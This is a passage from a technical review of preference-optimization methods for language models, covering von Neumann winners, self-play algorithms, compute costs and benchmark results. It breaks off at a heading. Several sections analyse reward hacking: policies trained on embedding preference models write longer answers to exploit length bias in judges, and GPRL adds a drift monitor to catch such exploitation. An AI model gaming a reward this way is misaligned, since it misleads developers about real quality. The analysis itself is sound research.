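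In a cycle of three responses, let a, b and c be the amounts by which the majorities for A over B, B over C, and C over A exceed 50%. The von Neumann winner produces A, B and C in the proportions b : c : a. Against this mixture, A gains a from B, which has weight c, and loses c to C, which has weight a, so the gain and loss cancel. The same is true for B and C. In the three-group example, the majorities are equal, so each response has a probability of one third.

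Munos and colleagues argue that such a mixture reflects a divided population better than a single response does. In their example, three groups of people each have a firm opinion about one pair of responses and are split evenly on the other two pairs. The first group prefers response 2 to response 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, a scalar reward model ranks response 1 first, and maximising its reward produces only that response. If the shares change to 37%, 32% and 32%, maximising the reward produces only response 2. The von Neumann winner changes only slightly, from probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30% for responses 1, 2 and 3 to 32%, 32% and 37%.

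Each user still receives a single response drawn at random from the mixture, however, so no individual user gets a compromise. Koriyama and Liang also object that the game is pessimistic because it prepares the policy for the worst possible opponent. They doubt that this is always the right goal for training a generative model.

### How the penalty changes the answer

In practice, most methods also subtract β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. In the game, each player pays this penalty. Koriyama and Liang note that it makes the solution unique. If the payoff is the win rate, the solution π satisfies

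π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( P(y over π) / β )

where π_ref is the reference model and P(y over π) is the win rate of response y against the policy itself. Every response that the reference model can write therefore keeps some probability, including those that lose to everything else.

With a uniform reference model and β = 0.05, the 55%, 55% and 95% example gives these policies:

| Objective | A | B | C |
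|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed uniform opponent | 12% | 88% | 0.2% |
| Two-player game | 69% | 30% | 2% |

A stronger penalty can also stop the Condorcet winner from being the most likely response in the game. Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B gives a ratio of exp[(0.05 − 0.45π(C))/β], so A is more likely than B only if C has a probability below 1/9. When β is above about 0.18, the penalty keeps C's probability above 1/9, and B is more likely than A because it still gains so much from beating C. A developer who wants the Condorcet winner therefore needs a weak penalty or a reference model that rarely writes poor responses.

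### Win probabilities and log-odds give different mixtures

The developer must also decide whether to average preference probabilities or pair scores. Both agree on which response wins each pair, but they weigh the margins differently. Suppose 90% of judges prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. The margins over 50% are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and the log-odds are 2.197, 0.405 and 0.405. The formula for a three-way cycle works for both, and gives these equilibria without a penalty:

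| Quantity averaged | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference probability | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| Log-odds | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.730 |

C gets most of the probability because it beats A, and without C, a policy that writes B would lose to A. The log-odds mixture gives C even more weight, and it loses 51.9% of comparisons to a competitor that always writes B. The mixture is therefore not a von Neumann winner as defined by win rate.

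The log-odds mixture is also more sensitive to the preference model's confidence. If the model's estimate that A beats B rises from 99% to 99.99%, C's share rises from 85% to 92% in the log-odds mixture, but only from 71.0% to 71.4% in the probability mixture. Few developers could collect enough votes to distinguish those two estimates.

The argument for averaging log-odds is that it extends ordinary reward training. Under Bradley–Terry, a response's average log-odds against any opponent equal its reward minus the opponent's average reward. The opponent's average is the same for every response, so training on log-odds gives the same policy as training on the rewards. Training on average probabilities usually gives a different policy, because the logistic function compresses large differences. Zhang and colleagues use log-odds, and Munos and colleagues use probabilities.

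### Each opponent turns the embeddings into a scalar reward

With preference embeddings, a response's average log-odds score against an opponent is its score against the opponent's average embedding, as noted earlier. In a model with one block, if the response has coordinates (a1, a2) and the opponent's average embedding is (m1, m2), this gives

average score = (a1·m2 − a2·m1) / 0.1

where 0.1 is the temperature. For a given opponent, m1 and m2 are constants, so this is a linear function of the response's embedding. Additional blocks contribute terms of the same kind, multiplied by their gate weights. Against a fixed opponent, training on preference embeddings is therefore ordinary training on a scalar reward.

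The reward changes when the opponent does. For A, B and C spaced evenly on the circle, the average scores before division by the temperature are:

| Opponent | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes A | 0 | −0.866 | 0.866 |
| Always writes C | −0.866 | 0.866 | 0 |
| Always writes B | 0.866 | 0 | −0.866 |
| Writes each equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cycle appears only across rows, because changing the opponent changes which response is best. A developer who uses a cyclic preference model to train a policy against a fixed opponent therefore loses most of what distinguishes that model from a scalar one. Averaging preference probabilities also gives one reward per response for each opponent, although that reward is not linear in the embedding.

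### Training against the current policy

Self-play methods use the latest version of the policy as its own opponent. Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), by Wu and colleagues, works in rounds, and each round has three steps:

1. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt.
2. The preference model estimates each response's win rate by averaging its preference probabilities against all the responses in the set.
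3. Training adjusts the policy so that the logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its old one is as close as possible to η × (win rate − ½), measured by squared error.

The step size η controls how far the policy moves. With η = 1, a win rate of 70% sets a target of 0.2, which multiplies the response's probability by 1.22. A win rate of 30% multiplies it by 0.82. As Huang and colleagues explain, these steps approximate a standard algorithm for games called multiplicative weights:

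π_next(y) ∝ π_now(y) · exp( η · P(y over π_now) )

General Preference Optimization (GPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced with their embedding model, replaces the win rate with the average pair score and η with 1/β. The exact target also subtracts a constant that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Zhang and colleagues set this constant to zero, arguing that the scores are close to zero late in training, when the policy is near equilibrium. This approximation is less accurate early in training or if the policy never gets close to equilibrium.

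The step sizes used in experiments are far from those in the theory. Huang and colleagues list a regularisation value of 0.001 for SPPO. If this plays the same role as β in GPO, η is 1,000, and an exact update would multiply the probability of a response with a 51% win rate, relative to one with a 50% win rate, by about 22,000. A single pass through the data at a learning rate of 0.0000005 is unlikely to change the policy that much, so training presumably moves it in the direction of the theoretical update, but by less.

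### Why the latest policy can circle

Suppose response A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a two-thirds majority. If each round trains the policy to be the best reply to the previous one, a policy that writes only A is followed by one that writes only C, then only B, then only A again. Each of these policies loses to some response two thirds of the time. The average of any three consecutive policies writes A, B and C equally often and is the von Neumann winner.

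Smaller steps slow the circling but do not stop it. If A, B and C start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, one multiplicative update with η = 1 changes them to 0.508, 0.285 and 0.207. Their product falls from 0.03000 to 0.02995. The product is largest at the equilibrium, where all three probabilities are equal, so the policy has moved away from it.

The same thing happens from any other starting point that gives all three responses some probability. The three values of η × (win rate − ½) always sum to zero in this cycle, so multiplying the probabilities by the exponentials of these values leaves the product of the three probabilities unchanged. But the resulting values add up to more than 1, because the policy's average win rate against itself is ½ and the exponential function is convex. Rescaling them to add up to 1 lowers the product. Near the equilibrium, each round with η = 1 increases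 the policy's distance from it by about 0.5%, and the policy takes about 65 rounds to complete a circle.

The guarantees for SPPO's time-varying version and for GPO therefore apply to the average of the policies from all rounds. Zhang et al. and Huang et al. each prove that after T rounds, the average policy's disadvantage against its best opponent shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. This disadvantage is measured in log-odds for GPO and in win rate for the SPPO version.

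Huang and colleagues bound how far the best opponent's win rate can exceed 50%. The leading terms of the bound are η/4 + D/(ηT), where T is the number of rounds and D is the KL divergence of that opponent from the starting policy. With the best choice of η, they sum to √(D/T), so the constant √D matters as much as the rate 1/√T. If there are three responses and the starting policy is uniform, D can be as large as ln 3, or 1.10. The bound after three rounds is then 0.61, which is uninformative because no win rate can exceed 50% by more than 0.5.

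For whole texts, D can be much larger. If the best opponent always writes one particular response of 300 tokens, and the starting policy gives each token a 50% chance, D is 208. Reducing the bound to 10 percentage points would take about 21,000 rounds. Both teams trained for three rounds. Their policies may improve faster than the bound guarantees, but the theorems would not explain why.

The average policy is also awkward to use. Averaging the models' weights does not average their probabilities, so the developer would have to keep the model from every round and pick one at random for each prompt. The theorems do not cover the latest model on its own, which a developer would normally use.

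### Making the latest policy converge

Nash-MD, by Munos and colleagues, pulls the policy back towards the initial model. Its opponent is a geometric mixture of the two, which gives each response a probability proportional to

π_now(y)^(1−w) · π_initial(y)^w

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. The next policy starts from this mixture and favours the responses that beat it. In the two-thirds cycle with a uniform initial policy, a weight of just 1% is enough to reverse the 0.5% outward drift near the equilibrium.

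Munos and colleagues prove that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game, so the developer does not have to store earlier ones. The proof assumes a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable probability for every response. For language models, they use an approximation in which they sample one response from the policy and another from the mixture, then use the probability that the first is preferred as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. A second version, Nash-EMA, uses an opponent whose parameters are a moving average of past policies' parameters.

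Extragradient methods reduce circling by making a trial update, recomputing the rewards against the trial policy, and using those rewards to update the original policy. In the two-thirds cycle with η = 1, this changes the 0.5% outward drift per round into a 0.5% inward drift. Two such methods from 2025 are EGPO, by Zhou, Fazel and Du, and a method by Tiapkin and colleagues based on the Mirror Prox algorithm. Koriyama and Liang report that the Mirror Prox method guarantees geometric convergence for the latest policy, meaning that the remaining error shrinks by at least a fixed percentage each round.

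Koriyama and Liang prove a faster convergence rate for their own method. In each round, the opponent first adapts to the current policy, and then the policy adapts to the opponent, with an extra penalty for moving far from its previous version. The rate depends on how closely differences in reward can reproduce the payoffs, measured by the largest error left under the best choice of rewards. This error is zero when the payoffs are Bradley–Terry log-odds. Earlier guaranteed rates depended on the size of the payoffs, so they were slow even when differences in reward could reproduce the payoffs almost exactly.

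In the two-thirds cycle, no rewards can reduce the error, and each payoff is (2/3 − 1/2)/β. With β = 0.1, the remaining KL divergence from the equilibrium shrinks by at least 26% per round, so it is below 5% of its initial value after ten rounds. With β = 0.01, the guaranteed reduction is only 0.4% per round. A weaker penalty (smaller β) moves the equilibrium closer to the von Neumann winner, but training takes longer to reach it.

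The remaining difficulty is computational, because these updates require samples from a geometric mixture of two language models. Multiplying the models' next-token probabilities only approximates this mixture over whole responses. Koriyama and Liang know of no method that achieves this speed for all payoffs without a term of this kind.

### Introducing the cycles gradually

Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization (DSPPO), by Huang and colleagues, uses SPPO's update with their hybrid model but changes the pair scores from round to round. In round t, the score is

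s_t = (1 + λ/√t) · ranking term + (1 − λ/√t) · cyclic term

They set λ to 1 in their main experiments, so that the policy first learns which responses are generally better and then deals with cycles among similar ones. The weights are:

| Round | Weight of the ranking term | Weight of the cyclic term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The theorem allows for these changes because the scores approach their final values at a rate of 1/√t. An error in a pair score changes the preference probability by at most a quarter as much, so the early errors add a term to the bound that shrinks at the same rate as the rest.

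In a run of three rounds, however, the policy never trains on the full preferences. In the earlier example with rewards of 0.05, 0 and −0.05 and a cyclic term of 0.12, the three responses form a cycle under the full model. With DSPPO's weights, A beats C in every round up to 120, so in a short run the responses form a ranking. If DSPPO does better than SPPO after three rounds, it is more likely because it emphasizes the ranking more than because it handles cycles better.

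The first round uses only the reward, so it ignores any part of the ranking that ends up in the term labelled cyclic. The hybrid's non-zero mean embedding showed that this can happen. Moving that part into the reward before training, as described earlier, would avoid the problem. Values of λ above 1 cause another problem, because they initially give the cyclic term a negative weight, which reverses its cycles. Huang and colleagues found that values between 0.25 and 1 worked best and that negative values, which emphasise the cyclic term first, did worse.

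### Keeping the blocks separate

General Preference Reinforcement Learning (GPRL), by Umer and colleagues, is designed to prevent reward hacking, where a policy raises its reward by exploiting one feature, such as length, without improving overall. It builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

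GPRL samples eight responses and computes each one's average score against the other seven in each block of the preference embedding. It divides each block's averages by their standard deviation across the eight responses, then adds each response's results across blocks, weighted by the gate weights. This sum is the response's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces it.

A smaller group with two equally weighted blocks shows the effect:

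| Response | Block 1 | Block 2 | Average before scaling | Advantage after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | −0.03 | 0.135 | 0 |
| B | −0.10 | 0.02 | −0.040 | 0.23 |
| C | −0.20 | 0.01 | −0.095 | −0.23 |

The preference model favours A by a wide margin, but GPRL reinforces B, so the method optimises something other than the preferences the model learned. Scaling prevents the large differences in the first block from outweighing the small ones in the second. This helps if the first block measures something like verbosity and the policy is exploiting it, but if the differences in the second block are noise, scaling amplifies them.

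It also treats the blocks as meaningful, which the comparisons may not justify. Rotating the embeddings can mix the blocks without changing any prediction, so two preference models that agree on every pair could produce different advantages and train different policies.

Umer and colleagues prove that GPRL gives a balanced policy a higher advantage than one that exploits a single block if the exploiting policy's weighted losses in the other blocks exceed its weighted gain in that block. With three equally weighted blocks, a policy that gains 1 in one block and loses 0.6 in each of the others gets a lower advantage than the balanced policy, but one that loses only 0.4 in each gets a higher advantage. The condition follows from adding up the weighted gains and losses, and a scalar reward equal to the same weighted sum would give the same result. The proposition concerns the advantages in a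 single group and does not show that the policy converges to an equilibrium.

A drift monitor checks for exploitation during training. It records each block's share of the variance in scores between responses and measures the KL divergence of these shares from their initial values. If three blocks start with equal shares and later have 80%, 10% and 10%, the drift is 0.46. When the drift exceeds a chosen threshold, the controller multiplies each block's weight by (initial share / current share)^γ, rescaling the multipliers to average 1, and increases the penalty for leaving the reference model. In this example, γ = 0.5 gives the first block a multiplier of 0.45 and the others 1.27. Once the drift falls below the threshold, the weights and the penalty gradually return to normal.

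The monitor detects a change in the pattern of variation, which may have a harmless cause. If the policy learns to be consistently accurate, a block that measures accuracy will show less variance and the other blocks' shares will rise. The monitor could also miss an exploit that appears in every response. If all eight responses are equally long-winded, the verbosity block's share is small.

### A Markov chain in place of a game

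Koriyama and Liang proposed a different way to use pairwise preferences in June 2026, which they call Markov Chain from Human Feedback. Instead of looking for a policy that no opponent can beat, it repeatedly replaces a response with one that judges are likely to prefer. Using log-odds, the probability of moving from the current response x to a new response y is

P(x → y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( s(y,x) )

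The aligned policy is the chain's stationary distribution, which stays the same after another replacement. Under Bradley–Terry, exp(s(y,x)) equals exp(r(y)) divided by exp(r(x)), and exp(r(x)) is the same for every y. The next response therefore does not depend on the current one, and a single step gives the usual policy for a scalar reward.

With a cycle, the next response does depend on the current one. Take the majorities of 90%, 60% and 60% again, with a uniform reference model. From A, the chain moves to C 57% of the time, stays at A 38% of the time, and moves to B 4% of the time. Its stationary distribution can be compared with the results of other methods that use log-odds:

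| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward from average scores, β = 1 | 0.540 | 0.163 | 0.297 |
| Two-player game, β = 1 | 0.436 | 0.162 | 0.402 |
| Markov chain | 0.417 | 0.213 | 0.370 |
| Two-player game without a penalty | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.730 |

The chain and the penalised game both shift probability from A to C, which beats A. The penalty keeps both much closer to the uniform reference model than the von Neumann winner is. Koriyama and Liang prove that the two methods differ very little when the scores are close to differences in reward.

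They also compare the two methods step by step, starting from the reference model. In both, the first step is approximately ordinary training on the average scores, and the second adds a correction for the cyclic part. When that part is small, further steps change little. This gives some support for stopping after a few rounds, but only when preferences are nearly transitive and the objective is penalised.

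The chain always converges and has no step size to tune. In the two-thirds cycle, its distance from the stationary distribution shrinks by at least 31% per step. The chain can also improve a response on request. Suppose a user's favourite is A, but the system does not know this. Independent draws from the uniform mixture take three attempts on average to produce A. If the system instead starts with a random response and keeps replacing it with the one that a majority prefers to it, it reaches A in two attempts on average, because C leads to B and B leads to A.

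Like the penalised game, the chain can rank a Condorcet winner second. In the 55%, 55% and 95% example with a uniform reference model, it gives B a probability of 45% and A 40%. Multiplying all the pair scores by a large constant moves nearly all the probability to A, since the chain then rarely leaves a response that beats every other. Koriyama and Liang leave to future work the question of which fairness conditions from voting theory the chain satisfies.

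They also have not implemented the method for language models, which would need a sampler that takes the current response and draws a new one from the reweighted reference model. Rejection sampling could do this by drawing candidates from the reference model and accepting each with probability proportional to exp(s(y,x)), but it would discard most candidates when only rare responses beat the current one.

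## What trained policies gained and what the training cost

In every round of training, the preference model scores K responses to each prompt. The choice of preference model mainly affects how much compute this scoring takes.

### Scoring a group of responses

To score K responses, a scalar model or an embedding model processes each response once, which takes K passes. A joint ranker that processes every pair in both orders takes K(K − 1) passes, and each pass is longer because it contains two responses. Suppose the prompt has 200 tokens and each response has 500. For K = 8, the scalar or embedding model processes 8 × 700 = 5,600 tokens, and the joint ranker processes 56 × 1,200 = 67,200, or 12 times as many. For K = 64, the counts are 44,800 and about 4.8 million, or 108 times as many.

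Groups that large are less common in training than in answering hard questions, where a system may write many candidate solutions and return the best. Zhang and colleagues mention that this use is a particular problem for joint rankers. The embedding model also has to compute 2,016 pair scores for K = 64, but each takes only a few multiplications.

If the joint ranker reads from left to right, it can save some work by storing intermediate results for the prompt followed by each possible first response, then reading only the second responses. For K = 8, this cuts its token count to 200 + 8 × 500 + 56 × 500 = 32,200. An embedding model that stores intermediate results for the prompt reads 4,200 tokens, so the joint ranker still reads almost eight times as many.

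The difference is smaller when the whole training step is counted. This estimate assumes that the policy and preference model are the same size, that no results are stored, and that an update takes about as much compute as three forward passes. For eight responses, writing them, running the reference model for the penalty, and updating the policy take compute equivalent to 28,000 tokens. Scoring raises the total to 33,600 with an embedding model and 95,200 with a joint ranker, or 2.8 times as much. With 64 responses, the total with the joint ranker is 19 times the total with the embedding model.

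A judge that writes an analysis before each verdict uses even more compute. If each analysis is 500 tokens long, comparing every pair of eight responses in both orders means writing 28,000 tokens, seven times as many as the policy writes.

### Comparing fewer pairs

A developer who wants to keep a joint ranker can skip most of the comparisons. The token counts below use the same prompt and response lengths:

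| Scoring method | Passes, K = 8 | Tokens, K = 8 | Tokens, K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar or embedding model | 8 | 5,600 | 44,800 |
| Joint ranker, all pairs, both orders | 56 | 67,200 | 4,838,400 |
| Joint ranker, all pairs, one random order | 28 | 33,600 | 2,419,200 |
| Joint ranker, one response as anchor, both orders | 14 | 16,800 | 151,200 |
| Joint ranker, knockout, both orders | 14 | 16,800 | 151,200 |
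| Joint ranker, two opponents per response, both orders | 16 | 19,200 | 153,600 |

Each saving loses some information. Using a single random order turns position bias into noise in the scores.

An anchor is one response that all the others are compared with. In the two-thirds cycle, using A as the anchor gives C a win rate of 67% and B a win rate of 33%, even though all three do equally well against the whole group. Choosing a new anchor at random for each group removes this bias on average but makes individual updates noisier. Keeping the same anchor throughout training makes it a fixed opponent, so the policy trains on an ordinary scalar reward.

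A knockout tournament finds a winner but does not give the other responses comparable scores, because they face different opponents over different numbers of rounds.

Sampling opponents at random keeps the estimated win rate correct on average but adds noise. If A, B and C in the two-thirds cycle are equally likely to appear, A's expected win rate against the policy is 50%. The estimate has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points with seven random opponents and almost 10 with two.

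### Costs that embeddings do not remove

Noise from random opponents affects embedding models too. Halving this noise takes four times as many opponents, for example 28 instead of seven. The embedding model then needs 29 passes instead of eight, and a full joint ranker needs 812 instead of 56. With either model, the policy also has to write 21 more responses per prompt.

Umer and colleagues tested group sizes with GPRL, their method that scales each block of the embedding separately. With an 8-billion-parameter preference model, the policy's length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark was 47.8% with groups of two, 53.6% with four, 56.5% with eight and 56.7% with 16. Going from eight to 16 doubled the compute needed for generation and raised the win rate by 0.2 points.

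Self-play methods can compare the responses in a group with one another, so they need no extra samples. Nash-MD needs extra samples because its opponent is a mixture of the current and initial policies. Extragradient methods need a second set of samples for the trial policy, which roughly doubles the computation for generation and scoring.

Each further round of self-play requires new responses and new scores. Huang and colleagues used three rounds and generated five responses per prompt in each. The last round does not always help. With their 8-billion-parameter preference model and DSPPO, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, rose from 34.4% after the first round to 45.5% after the second, then fell to 44.7% after the third.

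Using the average policy, to which most of the convergence theorems apply, also requires storing the model from every round. An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so three rounds need 48 gigabytes. The 21,000 rounds in the earlier worked bound would need 336 terabytes. Zhang et al. and Huang et al. avoid this storage requirement by testing the latest policy from each round.

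Tuning also takes computation. GPRL's drift controller alone has five settings: the threshold, the reweighting strength, the factor that increases the penalty, the penalty's upper limit, and the recovery rate. Trying three values of each in every combination would take 243 training runs. DSPPO adds one setting, λ, and Huang and colleagues tried nine values of it, each with three rounds of training.

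### Higher win rates and longer answers

On AlpacaEval 2.0, a language model judges the policy's answer to each prompt against one from GPT-4-Turbo. The raw win rate is calculated directly from these verdicts. Because judges tend to favour longer answers, the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the policy would win if both answers were equally long.

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SPPO, which uses win rates, and with their own GPO, which uses average pair scores. They ran both methods with Bradley–Terry and embedding models of two sizes. After three rounds, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the results were:

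| Preference model size and method | Raw, Bradley–Terry | Raw, embedding | Length-controlled, Bradley–Terry | Length-controlled, embedding | Length, Bradley–Terry | Length, embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.12% | 45.61% | 40.01% | 36.06% | 2,136 | 2,498 |
| 2B, GPO | 44.20% | 48.25% | 42.21% | 37.74% | 2,151 | 2,582 |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.92% | 41.64% | 42.55% | 39.45% | 1,948 | 2,385 |
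| 8B, GPO | 38.56% | 41.54% | 40.37% | 38.98% | 1,969 | 3,249 |

In all four settings, the embedding models raised the raw win rate, by 0.7 to 4.1 points, and lowered the length-controlled rate, by 1.4 to 4.5 points. Answers were 17% to 65% longer. The paper gives their length in tokens, but AlpacaEval's software counts characters, and the figures fit characters better.

Training against either a Bradley–Terry or an embedding-based preference model raised the policy's length-controlled win rate well above its initial 23.07%. The choice between the two models had a much smaller effect.

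Zhang and colleagues suggest that embeddings may better capture the value of comprehensive answers, which can be helpful, detailed and well written at once. If so, the length-controlled win rate penalises a real improvement. Alternatively, the policy may have learned to exploit a preference for length that the preference model and the judge share.

The results across training rounds fit exploitation better. Policies trained with the embedding models had higher length-controlled win rates than those trained with Bradley–Terry in two of the four settings after the first round, but lower rates in all four after the second. In the 8B GPO run, their answers were longer than the Bradley–Terry policy's by 148 characters after the first round, 182 after the second and 1,280 after the third.

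That run also did badly on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers to 80 two-turn prompts out of 10. The policy's score fell from 8.03 before training to 7.54 after the third round, while the corresponding Bradley–Terry policy scored 8.26. The drop suggests that the extra length did not make the answers more complete and useful.

The researchers also tried to control length in training by dividing the change in a response's log-probability by the response's length. After one round with the 2B preference models and GPT-4o-mini as judge, the embedding policy had a length-controlled rate of 45.55%, against 45.51% for Bradley–Terry. They say this suggests that length normalisation can help. But ordinary GPO reached 55.66% with the embedding model and 53.15% with Bradley–Terry at the same stage with the same judge, and its answers were slightly shorter.

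One reason may be that this change does not penalise length. It targets the same average change per token in long and short responses, so a long response with a high score gets a larger total increase in log-probability. A developer who wants shorter answers has to include length in the reward or remove the length bias from the preference data.

A more accurate preference model does not always produce a better policy. The 8B embedding model was about 10 points more accurate on RewardBench than the 2B model, but the policy trained on it with GPO had a raw win rate almost seven points lower. GPO outperformed SPPO only with the 2B models in the third round, although Zhang and colleagues say it does so consistently. With the 8B models, SPPO had the higher raw win rate with both the Bradley–Terry and the embedding models.

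### Results from hybrid models

Huang and colleagues repeated part of this comparison and added their hybrid model. They used SPPO with all three types of preference model and also trained the hybrid with DSPPO, which emphasises the ranking in early rounds. The embeddings had four coordinates, and the hybrid had the same four plus a reward. Their third-round results were:

| Preference model and method | AlpacaEval, 2B | AlpacaEval, 8B | Arena-Hard, 2B | Arena-Hard, 8B | MT-Bench, 2B | MT-Bench, 8B |
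|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.13% | 33.13% | 29.9% | 29.9% | 8.07 | 8.07 |
| Bradley–Terry, SPPO | 40.08% | 40.56% | 40.9% | 43.7% | 8.08 | 7.99 |
| Embedding, SPPO | 40.25% | 41.14% | 42.1% | 41.2% | 7.70 | 7.55 |
| Hybrid, SPPO | 43.00% | 40.62% | 43.6% | 44.6% | 8.11 | 8.21 |
| Hybrid, DSPPO | 44.75% | 41.90% | 46.8% | 44.7% | 8.24 | 7.86 |

The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled, and the sizes refer to the preference model.

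In the later experiment, the plain embedding's length-controlled rate was 0.17 and 0.58 points higher than Bradley–Terry's, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found it 6.04 and 2.07 points lower with SPPO and the same judge, GPT-4o-mini. Answers were only 6% and 2% longer than with Bradley–Terry, so embeddings do not always lengthen answers as much as they did in the first study. MT-Bench scores fell again, and both embedding policies ended below the untrained model.

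With the 2B preference models, the hybrid combined with DSPPO beat Bradley–Terry by 4.67 points on AlpacaEval and 5.9 points on Arena-Hard. With the 8B models, the leads were 1.34 and 1.0 points. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so the sampling error of one win rate near 45% is about 2 points. The 5.9-point lead on that benchmark is therefore suggestive, while the 1.0-point lead could easily be due to chance.

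Huang and colleagues attribute the gains to better answers rather than longer ones, and treat the plain embedding policy's average of 2,168 characters as a sign of reward hacking. But the hybrid policy trained with SPPO wrote even longer answers, averaging 2,191 characters. On AlpacaEval, DSPPO's advantage over SPPO was slightly shorter answers, averaging 2,111 characters, at almost the same raw win rate (46.93% compared with 46.99% for SPPO).

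The schedule had a similar effect with the 8B preference model. Moving from λ = 0, which is ordinary SPPO, to λ = 1 raised the length-controlled rate from 40.62% to 41.90% but lowered the raw rate from 46.30% to 44.79%. The length-controlled rates for positive settings up to λ = 1 differed by at most about one point, too little to choose between them.

### Online training with separate blocks

Umer and colleagues report the largest gain. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with GPRL on fresh responses at every step and compared it with GRPO, the same kind of online training with a scalar Bradley–Terry reward. After three passes through the prompts, the AlpacaEval results were:

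| Training method | Preference model size | Length-controlled | Raw | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, Bradley–Terry | 2B | 39.87% | 38.21% | 1,925 |
| GPRL, three blocks | 2B | 51.08% | 45.21% | 1,699 |
| GRPO, Bradley–Terry | 8B | 41.92% | 40.51% | 1,893 |
| GPRL, three blocks | 8B | 56.51% | 48.33% | 1,600 |

With the 8B preference models, GPRL led by 14.59 points with length control and 7.82 points without it. GPRL also scored higher on MT-Bench (8.33 against 7.69) and on WildBench, which uses requests from real users (37.98 against 35.41). On Arena-Hard v2, it won 1.3% of comparisons against 0.8%, a difference of only two or three wins on 500 prompts.

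GPRL's raw win rate of 48.33% is almost the same as the 48.25% that Zhang and colleagues reached with GPO and the 2B embedding model, but GPRL's answers were 38% shorter. This is a substantial gain if users want concise answers.

Umer and colleagues say that the scalar baseline peaked before the third pass and then declined, but they used a later, weaker checkpoint for the comparison. Their appendix also gives the baseline's score as 43.18%, while the main results give 41.92%. Comparing each method's best checkpoint, chosen on separate validation prompts, would probably show a smaller lead.

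Stopping early also explains part of what the drift controller achieves. These are the length-controlled rates with the 8B preference model after each pass:

| Drift controller | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 49.74% | 55.92% | 52.84% | 51.46% | 47.82% |
| On | 49.83% | 53.96% | 56.51% | 56.84% | 56.47% |

Without the controller, stopping after two passes gives 55.92%, which is 0.6 points below the main result, with two thirds of the training. The controller is more useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop, because it prevents the later decline. With the 2B preference model, training with the controller also reached a higher peak, 51.08% compared with 48.62% without it.

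The controller's gain by the third pass is harder to explain. The controller intervenes when the drift exceeds 0.20, but the final drift without it was 0.11 with the 8B model and 0.18 with the 2B model. The drift may have briefly crossed the threshold earlier in training. If it did not, the controller never acted, and the differences between the runs are noise.

The length-controlled rate varied with the controller's threshold. It was 52.44% with a threshold of 0.05, below the 52.84% with no controller, and 55.62% with a threshold of 0.40. Umer and colleagues argue that a very low threshold stops the policy from learning legitimate differences between responses.

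Scaling each block separately mainly affected response length. When the researchers instead scaled all the blocks by one shared standard deviation, average length rose from 1,600 to 2,104. The length-controlled rate fell from 56.51% to 52.34%, but the raw rate fell only from 48.33% to 47.86%.

In the main experiments, the prompt gate was off and all three blocks had equal weight, so the gain does not show that the blocks represent separate qualities such as accuracy or style. Separate scaling may work simply because it reduces whichever differences are largest, and length often produces large ones.

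### Automated judges and small policies

All these benchmarks use GPT models as judges. The choice of judge can change the scores a great deal, so they are comparable only when the judge is the same. For example, the policy that Zhang and colleagues trained with the 2B Bradley–Terry model and GPO had a length-controlled win rate of 42.21% with GPT-4-Turbo as judge and 71.75% with GPT-4o-mini.

Results for one method can vary between papers, even on the same benchmark. For GPO with the 8B embedding model, Zhang and colleagues report an MT-Bench score of 7.54, while Umer and colleagues report 8.03. That difference of 0.49 is more than twice GPRL's 0.21 lead over the best earlier method in Umer and colleagues' MT-Bench results.

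Huang and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's judgments with one human annotator's on 500 pairs of AlpacaEval answers. The model and the annotator agreed on 442 pairs, or 88%. Three GPT judges ranked the third-round policies in the same order, with the hybrid first, the plain embedding second and Bradley–Terry third. The hybrid's lead over Bradley–Terry ranged from 0.89 points with GPT-4.1 to 3.06 with GPT-5-mini.

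This is evidence that the judge usually agrees with a person, but 58 disagreements in 500 are enough to matter when two policies differ by one or two points. A bias shared by all GPT models would also leave the order unchanged. A better check would be to have people vote on pairs of answers from the competing policies and to record the length of each answer.

The policies are all small, with 8 or 9 billion parameters, and most experiments start from a single Llama model. Huang and colleagues also trained a compressed version of Gemma-2-9B, using preference models based on Gemma-2B. This policy improved from 38.38% to 48.79% with Bradley–Terry and SPPO, and to 52.20% with the hybrid and DSPPO. They did not train it with the hybrid and SPPO, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the preference model from that of the schedule.

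Umer and colleagues applied GPRL to three other policies, whose length-controlled rates rose by 11 to 34 points. Gemma-2-9B reached 74.3%, compared with a published 72.4% for SimPO, which trains directly on preferred and rejected responses. On the original Llama policy, GPRL led SimPO by almost 12 points. The three additional policies have no scalar GRPO results for comparison, so their gains could come mostly from online training.

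SimPO is also a useful baseline for comparing training compute, because it does not need a preference model to score new responses throughout training. On the original Llama policy, it reached 44.70%, higher than scalar GRPO and every SPPO or GPO result that Zhang and colleagues obtained with GPT-4-Turbo as judge.

### How much of the gain could come from cycles

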